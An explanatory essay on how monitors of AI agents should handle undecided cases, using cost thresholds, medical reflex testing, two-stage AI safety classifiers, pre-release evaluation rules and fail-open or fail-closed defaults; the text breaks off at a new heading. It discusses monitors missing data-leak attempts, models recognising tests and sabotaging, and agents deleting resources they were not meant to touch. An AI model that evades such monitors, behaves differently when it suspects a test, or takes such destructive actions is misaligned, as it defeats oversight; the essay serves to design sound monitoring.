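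Suppose reviewers read 60 of the monitor's 492 undecided sessions and can settle 45. The monitor is probably abstaining too often, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of the 492 that reviewers could settle is about 63% to 84%. Reviewers may be overconfident, so the sessions they read should include some whose true answer the operator already knows.

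## When a third outcome is worth its cost

A "cannot determine" answer has a price, because someone has to do more work on the case. The argument for allowing the answer anyway has three premises:

1. Some results justify neither clearing a case nor blocking it.
2. A further step exists that costs less than the error to expect from acting at once.
3. The result will in fact trigger that step.

The third premise depends on how an organisation runs its system. Costs and probabilities are enough to test the other two.

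### Two thresholds

Suppose a session has probability p of being harmful. Clearing a harmful session is a miss and incurs a loss M. Blocking a harmless session incurs a loss B. A review incurs a loss R, and we assume for now that it always finds the right answer.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clear | p × M |
| Block | (1 − p) × B |
| Review | R |

The operator should clear if p is below R/M, because the expected loss from clearing, p × M, is then less than the loss from reviewing, R. The operator should block if p is above 1 − R/B, because the expected loss from blocking, (1 − p) × B, is then less than R. Between these two thresholds, reviewing has the lowest expected loss.

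Without the option of review there is one threshold, B/(M + B). At that probability clearing and blocking have the same expected cost, MB/(M + B), and at any other probability the better of the two costs less. A review that costs more than this is never worth ordering, so the middle zone exists only if

R < MB/(M + B).

This also clarifies the first premise. If clearing and blocking are the only options, one of them always has an expected loss no higher than the other's, and even a very doubtful result justifies choosing that option. A result justifies neither action only when investigating further would have a lower expected loss than either.

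Chow derived the rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), assuming that every error carries the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and reject anything in between, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. The rejection zone disappears once the penalty for a rejection reaches half the penalty for an error, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time. Pietraszek gave the condition for errors with unequal penalties in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (2005).

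Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing threshold", treat without testing above the "test-treatment threshold", and order the test only between the two. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes this as splitting one treatment threshold into two.

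### The cost of 492 undecided sessions

In the example of 10,000 agent sessions, suppose a miss costs 1,000, a wrongful block 20 and a review 5. The thresholds are then 5/1,000 = 0.5% and 1 − 5/20 = 75%. The table shows the cost of each action for each group of sessions.

| Monitor's answer | Chance of harm | Clear all | Block all | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (100) | 80% | 80,000 | 400 | 500 |
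| Cannot decide (492) | 2.4% | 12,000 | 9,600 | 2,460 |
| Cleared (9,408) | 0.09% | 8,000 | 188,000 | 47,040 |

The policy with the lowest total cost, 10,860, is to block the flagged sessions, review the undecided ones and clear the rest. If the operator could only clear or block sessions, the total would be at least 18,000. Most of the 10,860 comes from the 8 harmful sessions that the monitor wrongly cleared, which reviewing undecided sessions does not catch.

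If a review cost 25, the middle zone would disappear, because 25 is above the limit MB/(M + B) of 19.6. A review would even cost more than wrongly blocking the session. Reviewing all 492 undecided sessions would cost 12,300 and blocking them would cost 9,600, so the operator should block them.

The operator does not need a precise estimate of the risk to choose a review, since a review is the right choice at any probability of harm between 0.5% and 75%. But the choice does depend on the base rate. If 0.2% of sessions were harmful instead of 1%, a "cannot decide" answer would mean a 0.49% chance of harm, and the operator should clear those sessions without a review.

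A review may also cost more for some sessions than for others. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives thresholds that account for this. If delaying an honest user raised the cost of reviewing a harmless session from 5 to 8, the thresholds would move to 0.8% and 71%.

Many operators will not know these costs. Pietraszek found that the assumed cost of an undecided case strongly affected how many cases his classifiers left undecided, and he proposed two ways to avoid estimating it. The operator can cap the share of undecided cases and minimise the cost of errors among the rest, or cap the cost of errors and leave as few cases undecided as possible. With either method, the operator still needs to know the cost of a miss relative to that of a wrongful block.

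### Reviewers who make mistakes

A real reviewer will sometimes release a harmful session or block a harmless one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the thresholds for an imperfect medical test. Applied to a reviewer, they are

lower threshold = [R + (1 − specificity) × B] / [sensitivity × M + (1 − specificity) × B]

upper threshold = [specificity × B − R] / [specificity × B + (1 − sensitivity) × M].

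If reviewers have 100% sensitivity and specificity, the thresholds reduce to R/M and 1 − R/B. At 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the lower threshold rises only from 0.5% to 0.7%, but the upper one falls from 75% to 12%. Misses are so harmful here that the operator should block any fairly suspicious session rather than risk a reviewer releasing it.

For example, each flagged session has an 80% chance of being harmful, and the chance would still be about 30% if such a reviewer called it harmless. The operator should block a session with a 30% chance too, so the review could not change the decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* likewise states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

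Having these fallible reviewers check the undecided sessions would cost 4,140: 2,460 for the reviews, 1,200 for missed harm and 480 for wrongful blocks. That is still less than half the cost of blocking all the undecided sessions. However, the reviewers' sensitivity has to be measured on undecided sessions, which are probably harder than average. At the same specificity, review remains cheaper than blocking them all as long as reviewers catch at least 45% of the harmful ones.

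### Is there a step that is cheap enough?

The invented example favours review because a miss costs 200 times as much as a review. The margin is much smaller in ordinary content moderation. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of human review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error, based on reviewers' pay and the customers a platform loses through errors. Most of the researchers work for the moderation company Zefr.

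Researchers trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision was wrong, and sent the doubtful decisions to human reviewers. One test used about 900 decisions by GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong. The researchers reported that sending 148 decisions to reviewers cut the expected cost from $127 to $38.

The reported saving is too large. At the paper's own cost ratio, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80, more than the reported total. The formula leaves out the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, then subtracts that cost again. Counting every cost once gives a total of about $123, a saving of 3%.

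Chow's rule predicts a small saving. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it is worthwhile only for decisions that are more than 64% likely to be wrong. The reported figures imply that about 100 of the 148 decisions (68%) were wrong. If both kinds of error cost the same, reversing the 148 decisions without review would have cost less than reviewing them, except where the language model had answered "inconclusive".

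A further step can also use many resources and improve accuracy only slightly. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) tested a system that detects malicious software and can pass difficult cases to a language model. The language model reviewed 31.1% of 12,439 cases. This raised the average cost of analysis from 6.65 to 14.07 units and the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, improved by 0.0041. Such a reviewer is worth having only if the few errors it corrects are very expensive.

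Sometimes the further step makes things worse. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) studied monitors that predict when an AI agent will fail, so that the operator can restart it. They showed that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending on how often the new attempt succeeds. Suppose 50 of every 100 attempts would fail, and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of the failures and 90% of the successes. It stops 50 attempts, 5 of which would have succeeded. If none of the restarted attempts succeed, because too little of the budget is left, the success rate falls by 5 points. If 80% of them succeed, the restarts add 40 successes, for a net gain of 35 points.

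Jain and Vedam also tested whether recorded runs of a coding agent could show which was better, restarting or continuing. Their method returns "restart", "continue" or "abstain", and it returned "abstain" in all 103 comparisons. A less cautious method might have produced some answers, but caution was reasonable because one model's apparent gain of 2.29 points from restarting came from a single failed attempt. An operator who wants to rely on a further step therefore needs evidence both that the monitor is accurate and that the step works.

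### When more runs can settle the question

If a result is inconclusive because of chance variation, more runs can resolve it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing method that gives an AI agent a result of "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". The agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above a required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. The interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. If the agent succeeds at the same 90% rate over 200 runs, the lower end rises to just above 85% and the agent passes.

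Evaluators do not have to fix the number of runs in advance. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough for one of two decisions. The investigator first chooses how much risk of each wrong decision to accept.

For example, suppose an agent with a 90% success rate is good enough and one with an 80% rate is not. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of failing the good agent and a 10% chance of passing the bad one. After each run, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio, which starts at 1:

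- A failed run is twice as likely from the bad agent (20% against 10%), so it multiplies the ratio by 2.
- A successful run is 8/9 as likely from the bad agent (80% against 90%), so it multiplies the ratio by 8/9.
- The agent fails if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18. It passes if the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Otherwise the evaluator does another run.

Twenty successes in a row are enough for a pass, and five failures in a row for a fail. Eight successes and two failures give a ratio of only about 1.6, so testing continues, even though an 80% success rate might look like a clear failure.

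By Wald's formulas, this test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 80% or 90%. Bhardwaj gives 109 runs for a fixed-size test with the same risks. (Bhardwaj reports 34 runs for the sequential test at a true rate of 80%, but the formula in the paper gives 54.) An agent with a true rate of about 85% takes the longest to test, around 80 runs on average, because its results don't consistently favor either rate. If the budget runs out before the ratio reaches either limit, the result is inconclusive.

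The evaluator must set the limits beforehand. If the evaluator instead checks an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stops as soon as it looks favourable, a bad agent gets many chances to pass by luck.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing within a single run. A separate model scores each step the agent takes, and after each step the test compares how likely the scores so far would be in a successful run and in a failed one. The user sets the acceptable rate of false alarms. If successful and failed runs produce the same pattern of scores, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many steps are scored, and no test based on those scores can do better than guessing.

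### Error against coverage

Many monitors give a score instead of one of three fixed answers, so the operator has to decide how many cases to leave undecided. A curve of error rate against coverage, the share of cases decided, shows the options. To draw it, researchers rank all decisions from most to least trustworthy, keep the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and plot the error rate among those kept. If the ranking is useful, the error rate starts low and rises as coverage grows.

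*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) drew such curves for three guardrails, which are runtime monitors that look for harmful text and attacks. Privacy rules often prevent a company from reading its users' messages to check whether a guardrail was right. The Microsoft researchers therefore trained separate models to estimate the chance that each guardrail decision was correct. They used 13 public datasets and always tested these models on a dataset left out of training.

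The guardrails got about a third or more of their decisions wrong on this difficult material. With the best ranking for each guardrail, an operator could keep 24 to 36% of the decisions at an error rate of at most 10%, or 37.5 to 52% at an error rate of 15%. The average error rate over all levels of coverage was 33 to 44% without a ranking and 17 to 22% with one. The ranking was clearly useful, but an operator who wanted an error rate of 15% would still need another way to decide about half of the cases or more.

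Faulkner and colleagues took these figures from test data whose right answers they knew. An operator without those answers would have to choose the cut-off in advance, and might get a different error rate.

The overall error rate of the decisions an operator keeps can hide a higher error rate among the last ones added. With the guardrail Qwen3Guard, the operator could keep about 36% of decisions at a 10% error rate or 60% at a 20% error rate. Out of 100 decisions, the first 36 would contain 3.6 errors and the first 60 would contain 12. The 24 extra decisions would then contain 8.4 errors, an error rate of 35%. Accepting those 24 makes sense only if reviewing a decision costs more than 35% as much as an error.

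A single average can also mislead. One of the ranking models, which received only a scrambled version of each message for extra privacy, lowered the average error rate by 18 to 35%. But for two of the guardrails, it could keep fewer than 2% of decisions at a 10% error rate.

These curves also count every error equally. In the example of 10,000 sessions, clearing all the undecided sessions gives an overall error rate of 0.4% and costs 12,000, while blocking them all gives an error rate of 5.1% and costs 9,600. Clearing costs more, despite looking far better on a curve, because misses are much worse than wrongful blocks. An operator whose errors differ in cost should plot the cost of errors instead of their number.

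### Why not report a probability?

A probability contains more information than a category, and operators with different costs need different thresholds. If a miss cost another operator 100 instead of 1,000, that operator should clear any session with less than a 5% chance of harm, so the undecided sessions, at 2.4%, would need no review. An operator who saw only "cannot determine" could not work this out. When a reliable probability is available, it should accompany the category.

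But the probabilities that AI systems produce are often unreliable. In the CorrectGuard study, even the best model's predicted chance of being correct was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues concluded that the scores were useful for ranking decisions but should not be read as estimates of accuracy. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong.

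Choosing a category requires less precision than estimating a probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system following Chow's rule only has to determine which side of each threshold a case is on. If the upper threshold is 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Language models that decide when to ask for help have trouble both estimating their chance of being right and choosing the threshold below which to ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and spotting toxic comments. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. If an error is four times as bad as asking a person for help, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

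The researchers told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was for each type of case, then measured how often each model asked for help. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B usually asked even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. GPT-5-mini thus behaved as if asking for help were about half as bad as an error, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about a tenth as bad. When the researchers gave no accuracy figure, the models' choices implied overconfidence in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

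Telling models the costs raised the share of correct choices from 65% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, but only from 62% to 64% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the models also reasoned for longer, the shares reached 87% and 79%. After training on worked cost calculations, Qwen3.5-9B chose almost perfectly when it was given the accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. An operator who knows the costs would therefore do better to set the thresholds outside the model and check its probabilities against known cases.

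A probability also doesn't show what to do next. A crashed session needs a rerun and an ambiguous one needs a different kind of check, but a report that gave only "1%" for both would make them look the same.

### "The final action is yes or no anyway"

When no further step is possible, a third answer only postpones the decision, because every session must eventually be cleared or blocked. A monitor that must decide at once, with nobody to consult, should block sessions above the threshold B/(M + B) and clear those below it. In the example, the threshold is 2.0%, and the monitor would block all 492 undecided sessions.

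When a review is possible, though, it changes the final actions. An accurate reviewer would block the 12 harmful sessions and clear the other 480, whereas a monitor without a reviewer has to treat all 492 alike. Blocking them all would cost 9,600 in wrongful blocks, while reviewing them would cost 2,460.

R should also include the loss caused by the delay. If holding each session for review added 15 in lost work, R would be 20, just above the limit of 19.6, and the operator would do better to block the undecided sessions at once.

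## Reflex testing after an unclear first result

An undecided result can lead to a second test instead of a human review, as it often does in medicine. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, calls this reflex testing, in which the first result automatically triggers another test under rules that laboratory experts set in advance. For example, if a patient's total bilirubin (a pigment in the blood) is above the normal range, the laboratory then measures one particular form of it.

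### Reflex tests and other second tests

A reflex test uses a different method from the first test and is run only for patients whose first result meets a specified condition. Repeating the first test mainly helps after an accident such as a spoiled sample. Giving everyone both tests costs more and produces extra false alarms. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies* gives the example of thyroid testing, in which the laboratory measures the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, then measures the thyroid's own hormones only if the first level is abnormal, so doctors can't forget to order the second test and have no reason to order both for every patient.

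A specialist can also look at a result alongside the patient's history and decide to add a test, which laboratories call reflective testing. Murphy (2021), in *Reflex and reflective testing*, writes that automatic rules add most of the extra tests in Britain's highly automated laboratories, while specialists add far fewer. A specialist may notice something the rule does not cover, but can read only a small share of the results.

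Reflex testing can also follow a clear first result. After a positive antibody test for hepatitis C, many laboratories automatically test the same blood sample for the virus itself, so the patient doesn't have to come back. The share of Spanish hospitals doing this rose from 31% in 2017 to 89% in 2019, according to *Integrated Diagnosis of Hepatitis B, C, and D Viruses and HIV*.

### An equivocal cervical smear

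A cervical smear test checks cells from the cervix for changes that could lead to cancer. When the cells look unusual but not clearly abnormal, laboratories report "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", or ASC-US. This category makes up 1.5 to 5.7% of screening results, according to *High-risk human papillomavirus genotyping in women with atypical squamous cells*. *HPV-DNA testing for cervical cancer precursors* reports that even experts often disagree about which smears belong in it.

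A doctor can repeat an unclear smear or send the woman straight to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. The laboratory can also test for the types of human papillomavirus (HPV) that cause cervical cancer. The HPV test detects viral DNA, so it does not depend on anyone's judgement of how the cells look.

A large American trial, known as ALTS, compared these options in 3,488 women with an ASC-US smear. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of three groups:

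- Immediate colposcopy for everyone.
- HPV triage, with colposcopy if the HPV test was positive or a new smear showed severe changes.
- Repeat smears every six months, with colposcopy only if one showed severe changes.

All the women had a colposcopy after two years. The researchers were looking for CIN3, the most severe grade of precancerous change. *Comparison of three management strategies for patients with atypical squamous cells* (2001) reports that 5.1% of the women had it at the start. The table gives the paper's estimates for each test at the start, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

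| Next test | Referred to colposcopy | CIN3 cases referred | Chance of CIN3 if not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPV test | 56.1% | 96.3% | 0.4% |
| Repeat smear, refer if ASC-US or worse | 58.6% | 85.3% | 1.8% |
| Repeat smear, refer only if severe | 6.9% | 44.1% | 3.1% |

The HPV test and the repeat smear with the lower threshold sent about the same share of women to colposcopy, but the HPV test missed only a quarter as many cases of CIN3. French (2003), in *HPV Triage for ASC-US Pap Results Makes Sense*, reports that a new smear, taken two months later on average, showed ASC-US again in only 32% of the women, so the repeat smear's weakness was not that it gave the same result again. A changed result can look like new information when much of the change is due to chance.

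According to *Results of a randomized trial on the management of cytology interpretations*, immediate colposcopy found only 53.6% of the CIN3 cases that doctors diagnosed over two years. Repeat smears with the high threshold found 54.6% while referring 12.3% of women, and HPV triage found 72.3% while referring 55.6%. Colposcopy, the reference standard at the start of the trial, missed nearly half of the cases, although some may have developed later.

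The initial HPV test alone was positive in 92.4% of the women diagnosed with CIN3 at any point. Much of the gap between 92.4% and 72.3% therefore arose after referral, when colposcopy failed to find the disease, and a good second test could not make up for that. Repeat smears could match the HPV test, with a sensitivity of 95.4%, if doctors referred every woman with ASC-US or worse, but this took two visits and sent 67.1% of women to colposcopy. The researchers concluded that HPV triage was at least as sensitive as immediate colposcopy and needed about half as many referrals.

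The same test was much less useful after a slightly more abnormal smear. ALTS also enrolled 1,572 women whose smears showed definite but mild changes. *Human papillomavirus viral load in predicting high-grade CIN in women* reports that about 85% of them had a positive HPV test, so most would still have gone on to colposcopy if the test had been used to decide who needed one.

Current American guidelines, which the professional society ASCCP issued in 2019, recommend colposcopy when a woman's immediate risk of CIN3 or cancer is at least 4%. According to *Validation of the indication for colposcopy*, they refer women with both ASC-US and a positive HPV test. The HPV test is useful here because it moved almost half of the women in ALTS below the threshold. The risk in ALTS was 5.1% after the smear alone, 8.8% with a positive HPV test and 0.4% with a negative one.

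*Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, published in September 2026, still used the 2019 guidelines as its standard for correct answers. Those guidelines have a different rule for an unsatisfactory smear, which is an invalid result. The doctor repeats the smear within four months.

### Three tests for HIV

American laboratories test for HIV in a fixed sequence, which CDC's *Technical Update for HIV Nucleic Acid Tests Approved for Diagnostic Purposes* sets out:

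1. The screening test looks for antibodies against HIV and for a protein from the virus.
2. If the screening test is positive, the laboratory runs a differentiation test. It looks only for antibodies, and it distinguishes HIV-1 from HIV-2, a type that is rare in the United States.
3. If the differentiation test is negative or inconclusive, the laboratory runs a nucleic acid test, which looks for the virus's genetic material.

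When a positive HIV screening test is followed by a negative antibody test, the patient may have caught HIV too recently to have made enough antibodies, or the screening test may have been wrong. If the nucleic acid test finds the virus, the patient has a recent infection. If it doesn't, the laboratory usually classifies the screening result as a false positive, as *Navigating false positive HIV test results* explains.

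The rules also cover results that remain unclear. *Suggested Reporting Language for the HIV Laboratory Diagnostic Testing Algorithm* (2025), from the association of American public health laboratories (APHL), gives separate instructions for each inconclusive result of one widely used differentiation test. If the result is inconclusive for HIV-2, the laboratory first repeats the test on the same blood. If it is inconclusive for HIV in general, the laboratory goes straight to the nucleic acid test. When that test finds no HIV-1, the laboratory sends the sample for a specialised HIV-2 test or recommends starting again with new blood in two to four weeks. Until the sequence is complete, the report should call the results pending.

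The CDC writes that a test sequence "should not end with an indeterminate result". New York's guideline still followed the CDC sequence and APHL's reporting language in August 2026 (New York State Department of Health, 2026).

Doctors may order the nucleic acid test second, for example when a patient has symptoms after a recent exposure. CDC does not recommend this sequence as standard. It can cost more, and without the antibody test the laboratory often can't tell a recent infection from an old one.

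### A second test for the 492 sessions

In the example of 10,000 agent sessions, the monitor's result was inconclusive for 492, of which 12 were harmful. If these sessions automatically go to a second test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, that test flags about 11 of the 12 harmful sessions and 24 of the 480 harmless ones.

The second test's flags are right about 31% of the time (11 of 35). Its clearances are much more reliable, because only 1 of the 457 sessions it clears is harmful. The table shows the results for all 10,000 sessions if the operator blocks every flagged session. The last row describes a second test that shares the monitor's weaknesses.

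| Treatment of the 492 sessions | Harmful sessions blocked, of 100 | Harmless sessions blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear them all | 80 | 20 |
| Block them all | 92 | 500 |
| Use the second test | 91 | 44 |
| Use a second test with shared errors | 84 | 44 |

The second test blocks almost as many harmful sessions as blocking all 492 sessions would, and it wrongly blocks less than a tenth as many harmless ones. Its cost must still be below the limit set by the cost thresholds.

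Also giving the second test to the 9,408 cleared sessions would catch about 7 of the 8 harmful ones among them, but it would flag 470 harmless sessions and require about 20 times as many tests. The operator gets most of the benefit by retesting a small share of the sessions because the monitor's unclear results show where it is least reliable.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the second test works as well on undecided sessions as on others, which may not be true. Suppose the second test misses 10 of all 100 harmful sessions, so its overall sensitivity is 90%. If 8 of those 10 misses are among the 12 undecided ones, it catches only 4 of the 12, and its sensitivity is 33% on the sessions where the operator uses it.

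With a specificity of 95%, the second test would then clear 464 of the undecided sessions, 8 of which would be harmful. The chance of harm in a cleared session would be 1.7%, only slightly lower than the 2.4% before the second test. The operator would probably treat these sessions as safe, although the second test had provided little evidence that they were.

In general, the chance that two tests both miss a harmful case is

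chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has missed.

If two tests each miss 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful cases get past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, 10% get past both, and the second test catches nothing the first missed. The second test's overall accuracy would be the same in both cases.

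Asking the same judge model again may not resolve an unclear result. If the judge couldn't decide because the transcript omits the output of a crucial command, it will still lack that output on the second reading. A different judge model may have the same difficulty if it reads the same transcript. Retrieving the missing output, or checking which files the agent changed, gives the second test evidence that the first lacked.

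Two tests can fail together even when they measure different things. The CDC warns that drugs people take to prevent HIV can keep the amount of virus low and delay the appearance of antibodies. Nucleic acid tests and antibody tests may then both miss the same infection.

The operator should therefore measure the second test's accuracy on undecided cases. Only 2.4% of the undecided sessions are harmful, so a few hundred chosen at random would include too few harmful ones. The operator could add planted sessions of the kind the monitor usually can't decide.

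### Two-stage monitors in AI

AI companies already use a cheap first test to decide which cases to send to an expensive second one. Some systems send on only the cases with an unclear first result, while others send on every case the first test flags as suspicious.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google DeepMind tested for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe first scores each request using internal activity that the model receiving the request produces anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the request. The system clears requests with low scores and flags those with high scores. If the score is in between, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

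Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that the combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Running Flash on 8% of requests would normally cost more than that, so the figure probably describes a setting that sends Flash fewer or shorter requests.

The error rate was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for the probe alone. These rates count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, so they aren't the share of requests misjudged. Most of the differences were within the margin of error, but the error rate was lowest when Flash was consulted on only some requests, and sending it more beyond that point raised the rate. Flash's verdict presumably replaced the probe's in cases where the probe had been confident and right.

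Google has put probes that draw on this work into Gemini. The results for the combined system, however, come from test data.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from a smaller Claude model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Unlike Google's system, it never refuses a request based on the probe alone.

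In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 of the cases the probe sent on ended in a refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version in which a single classifier read everything.

The saving did not visibly weaken the system. Testers trying to defeat it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. Those counts are too small to show which system is safer.

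Cunningham and colleagues also provide some evidence on shared errors. On about 7,000 attempts to get harmful information, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the small classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This fits the idea that a different method makes different mistakes, even though all three had learned from the same kind of training data. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair using the test data, so the combinations would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

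The monitor in Claude Code also rechecks every action it flags, but the second stage uses the same model and the same prompt except for the final instruction. The first stage is told to block when in doubt, and the second is told to reason carefully.

The figures given earlier for both stages show that, of the actions the first stage had flagged, the second released about 95% of the harmless ones and about 11% of the unauthorised ones. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the share the monitor missed rose from 1.8% after the first stage to 5.7% after the second.

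Asking the same model again removed most of the false alarms, probably because the first stage was designed to be quick and cautious. It did less to correct errors of judgement. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. Changing the prompt did not fix this without causing larger problems.

More information did help in a later test. Apollo Research attacked the monitor with artificial examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

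A second test run only on flagged cases can remove flags but cannot catch anything the first test cleared. In the example of 10,000 sessions, running it on the 100 flagged sessions would clear 19 of the 20 harmless ones but also 8 of the 80 harmful ones. Anthropic partly offsets such losses by having the first stage flag more than it otherwise would. Running the second test on uncertain cases instead can find additional harm, as it did with the 492 undecided sessions.

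### A reflex rule for evaluations

Evaluators could adopt similar rules for pre-release tests of AI models. A rule would state which result triggers a second test, what that test is, when it must be finished, and what the evaluators will conclude if the result is still unclear. The table gives three possible rules with illustrative numbers.

| Trigger | Second method | Deadline | If doubt remains |
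|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes over 90% of the hardest tasks | Longer tasks that experts grade | Three weeks | Report only a lower limit on its ability |
| The model mentions being tested in over 5% of runs | Scenarios based on records of real use | Three weeks | Draw no conclusion about ordinary use |
| Judge models disagree about a transcript | A check of the full logs and changed files | Three days | Count the transcript as undecided |

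Evaluators have to decide what will trigger a second test before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer could call every unwelcome result unclear and ask for another test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer retests after a failure and counts a pass on either test, the model's overall chance of passing rises to 36%, assuming the results are independent.

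The second method should address the cause of the doubt. A model that scores at the top of a scale needs harder tasks, which take time to build. METR added longer tasks about six months after its warning about Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators can realistically meet a three-week deadline only if they have prepared the harder tasks beforehand.

Making scenarios more realistic is also difficult because, in the AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, the sensitive situation itself often revealed that the scenario was a test. If evaluators remove the opportunity for sabotage to make a scenario more realistic, a clean result is only weak evidence that the model wouldn't sabotage anything. They could check the new scenarios on a model they have trained to misbehave only when it sees no signs of a test. If that model doesn't misbehave, the scenarios probably won't expose a similar one.

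Since some models may recognise a test without their outputs showing it, evaluators could also run the realistic scenarios on a random sample of models that did not set off the trigger. If those models behave worse in the realistic scenarios than in the original ones, the trigger is too narrow.

The deadline and the final outcome stop the testing sequence from continuing indefinitely. HIV laboratories can ask for new blood in two to four weeks because antibodies may have appeared by then. Waiting does not make an AI transcript clearer, so an evaluator who plans a third test should be able to say what new information it will provide.

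## What a running system does while the answer is unknown

A second test or a human review takes time, and meanwhile an agent may be waiting to run its next command. The system has to let the command run, stop it, or do something in between. It also needs a rule for when no answer comes, for example because the monitor is down.

### Four default actions

A monitor that gives no definite answer fails open if the action goes ahead and fails closed if the action is blocked. Holding means pausing the action until a reviewer or a second test settles the case. The agent can also keep working with its permissions reduced so that it can't do lasting damage. For example, it may read files but not change them.

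The best choice depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the action. The table compares a coding agent editing a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, with one deleting a customer database that has no backup.

| Default | Editing the file | Deleting the database |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | A bad edit goes in, but the user can restore the old version | The data may be gone before anyone reads the alert |
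| Fail closed | The agent loses a harmless step in most cases | The data survive, and the user can ask again |
| Hold | The agent waits for a decision of little importance | The user loses some time |
| Reduced permissions | The agent edits a separate copy | The agent writes the deletion command but cannot run it |

In the example of 10,000 sessions, an undecided session had a 2.4% chance of being harmful, and a wrongful block counted as a loss of 20. Suppose the same figures apply to a single action. If finding and repairing a bad edit counts as a loss of 100, the average loss is 2.4 from allowing an undecided edit and 19.5 from blocking it, so the monitor should fail open and allow the edit. If the action is a deletion, and a wrongful deletion counts as a loss of 5,000, the average loss from allowing it is 122, so the monitor should fail closed and block it.

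Holding an action works only if someone is available to decide whether it should proceed. If nobody is on duty at night, holding an action effectively blocks it. Stopping can also be dangerous in the physical world. For example, a robot that freezes while cooking leaves a pan on the stove. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) lists withdrawing from the situation, asking a person and exploring further as possible responses to uncertainty.

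It is not always obvious whether an action can be reversed. Anthropic describes honest mistakes in which an agent believes a resource belongs to a test when other people are using it. A user can delete a file that an agent posted on a public website, but not the copies that strangers have made. Someone also has to notice a bad edit before they can reverse it.

Claude Code sorts actions partly by how easily the user can check them afterwards. Edits inside the project folder skip the monitor because the user can review them through version control, while shell commands and edits elsewhere generally go to the monitor. Claude Code also has a "plan mode", in which the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan. According to Anthropic, the agent normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. Users choose this mode, but a system could switch to a similar mode when its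 monitor fails.

OpenAI places comparable limits on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Codex may read files or write within its workspace, but it needs approval to contact an unfamiliar website. If approval doesn't come, Codex can't access that website but can continue the rest of its work.

### When the safety filter is down

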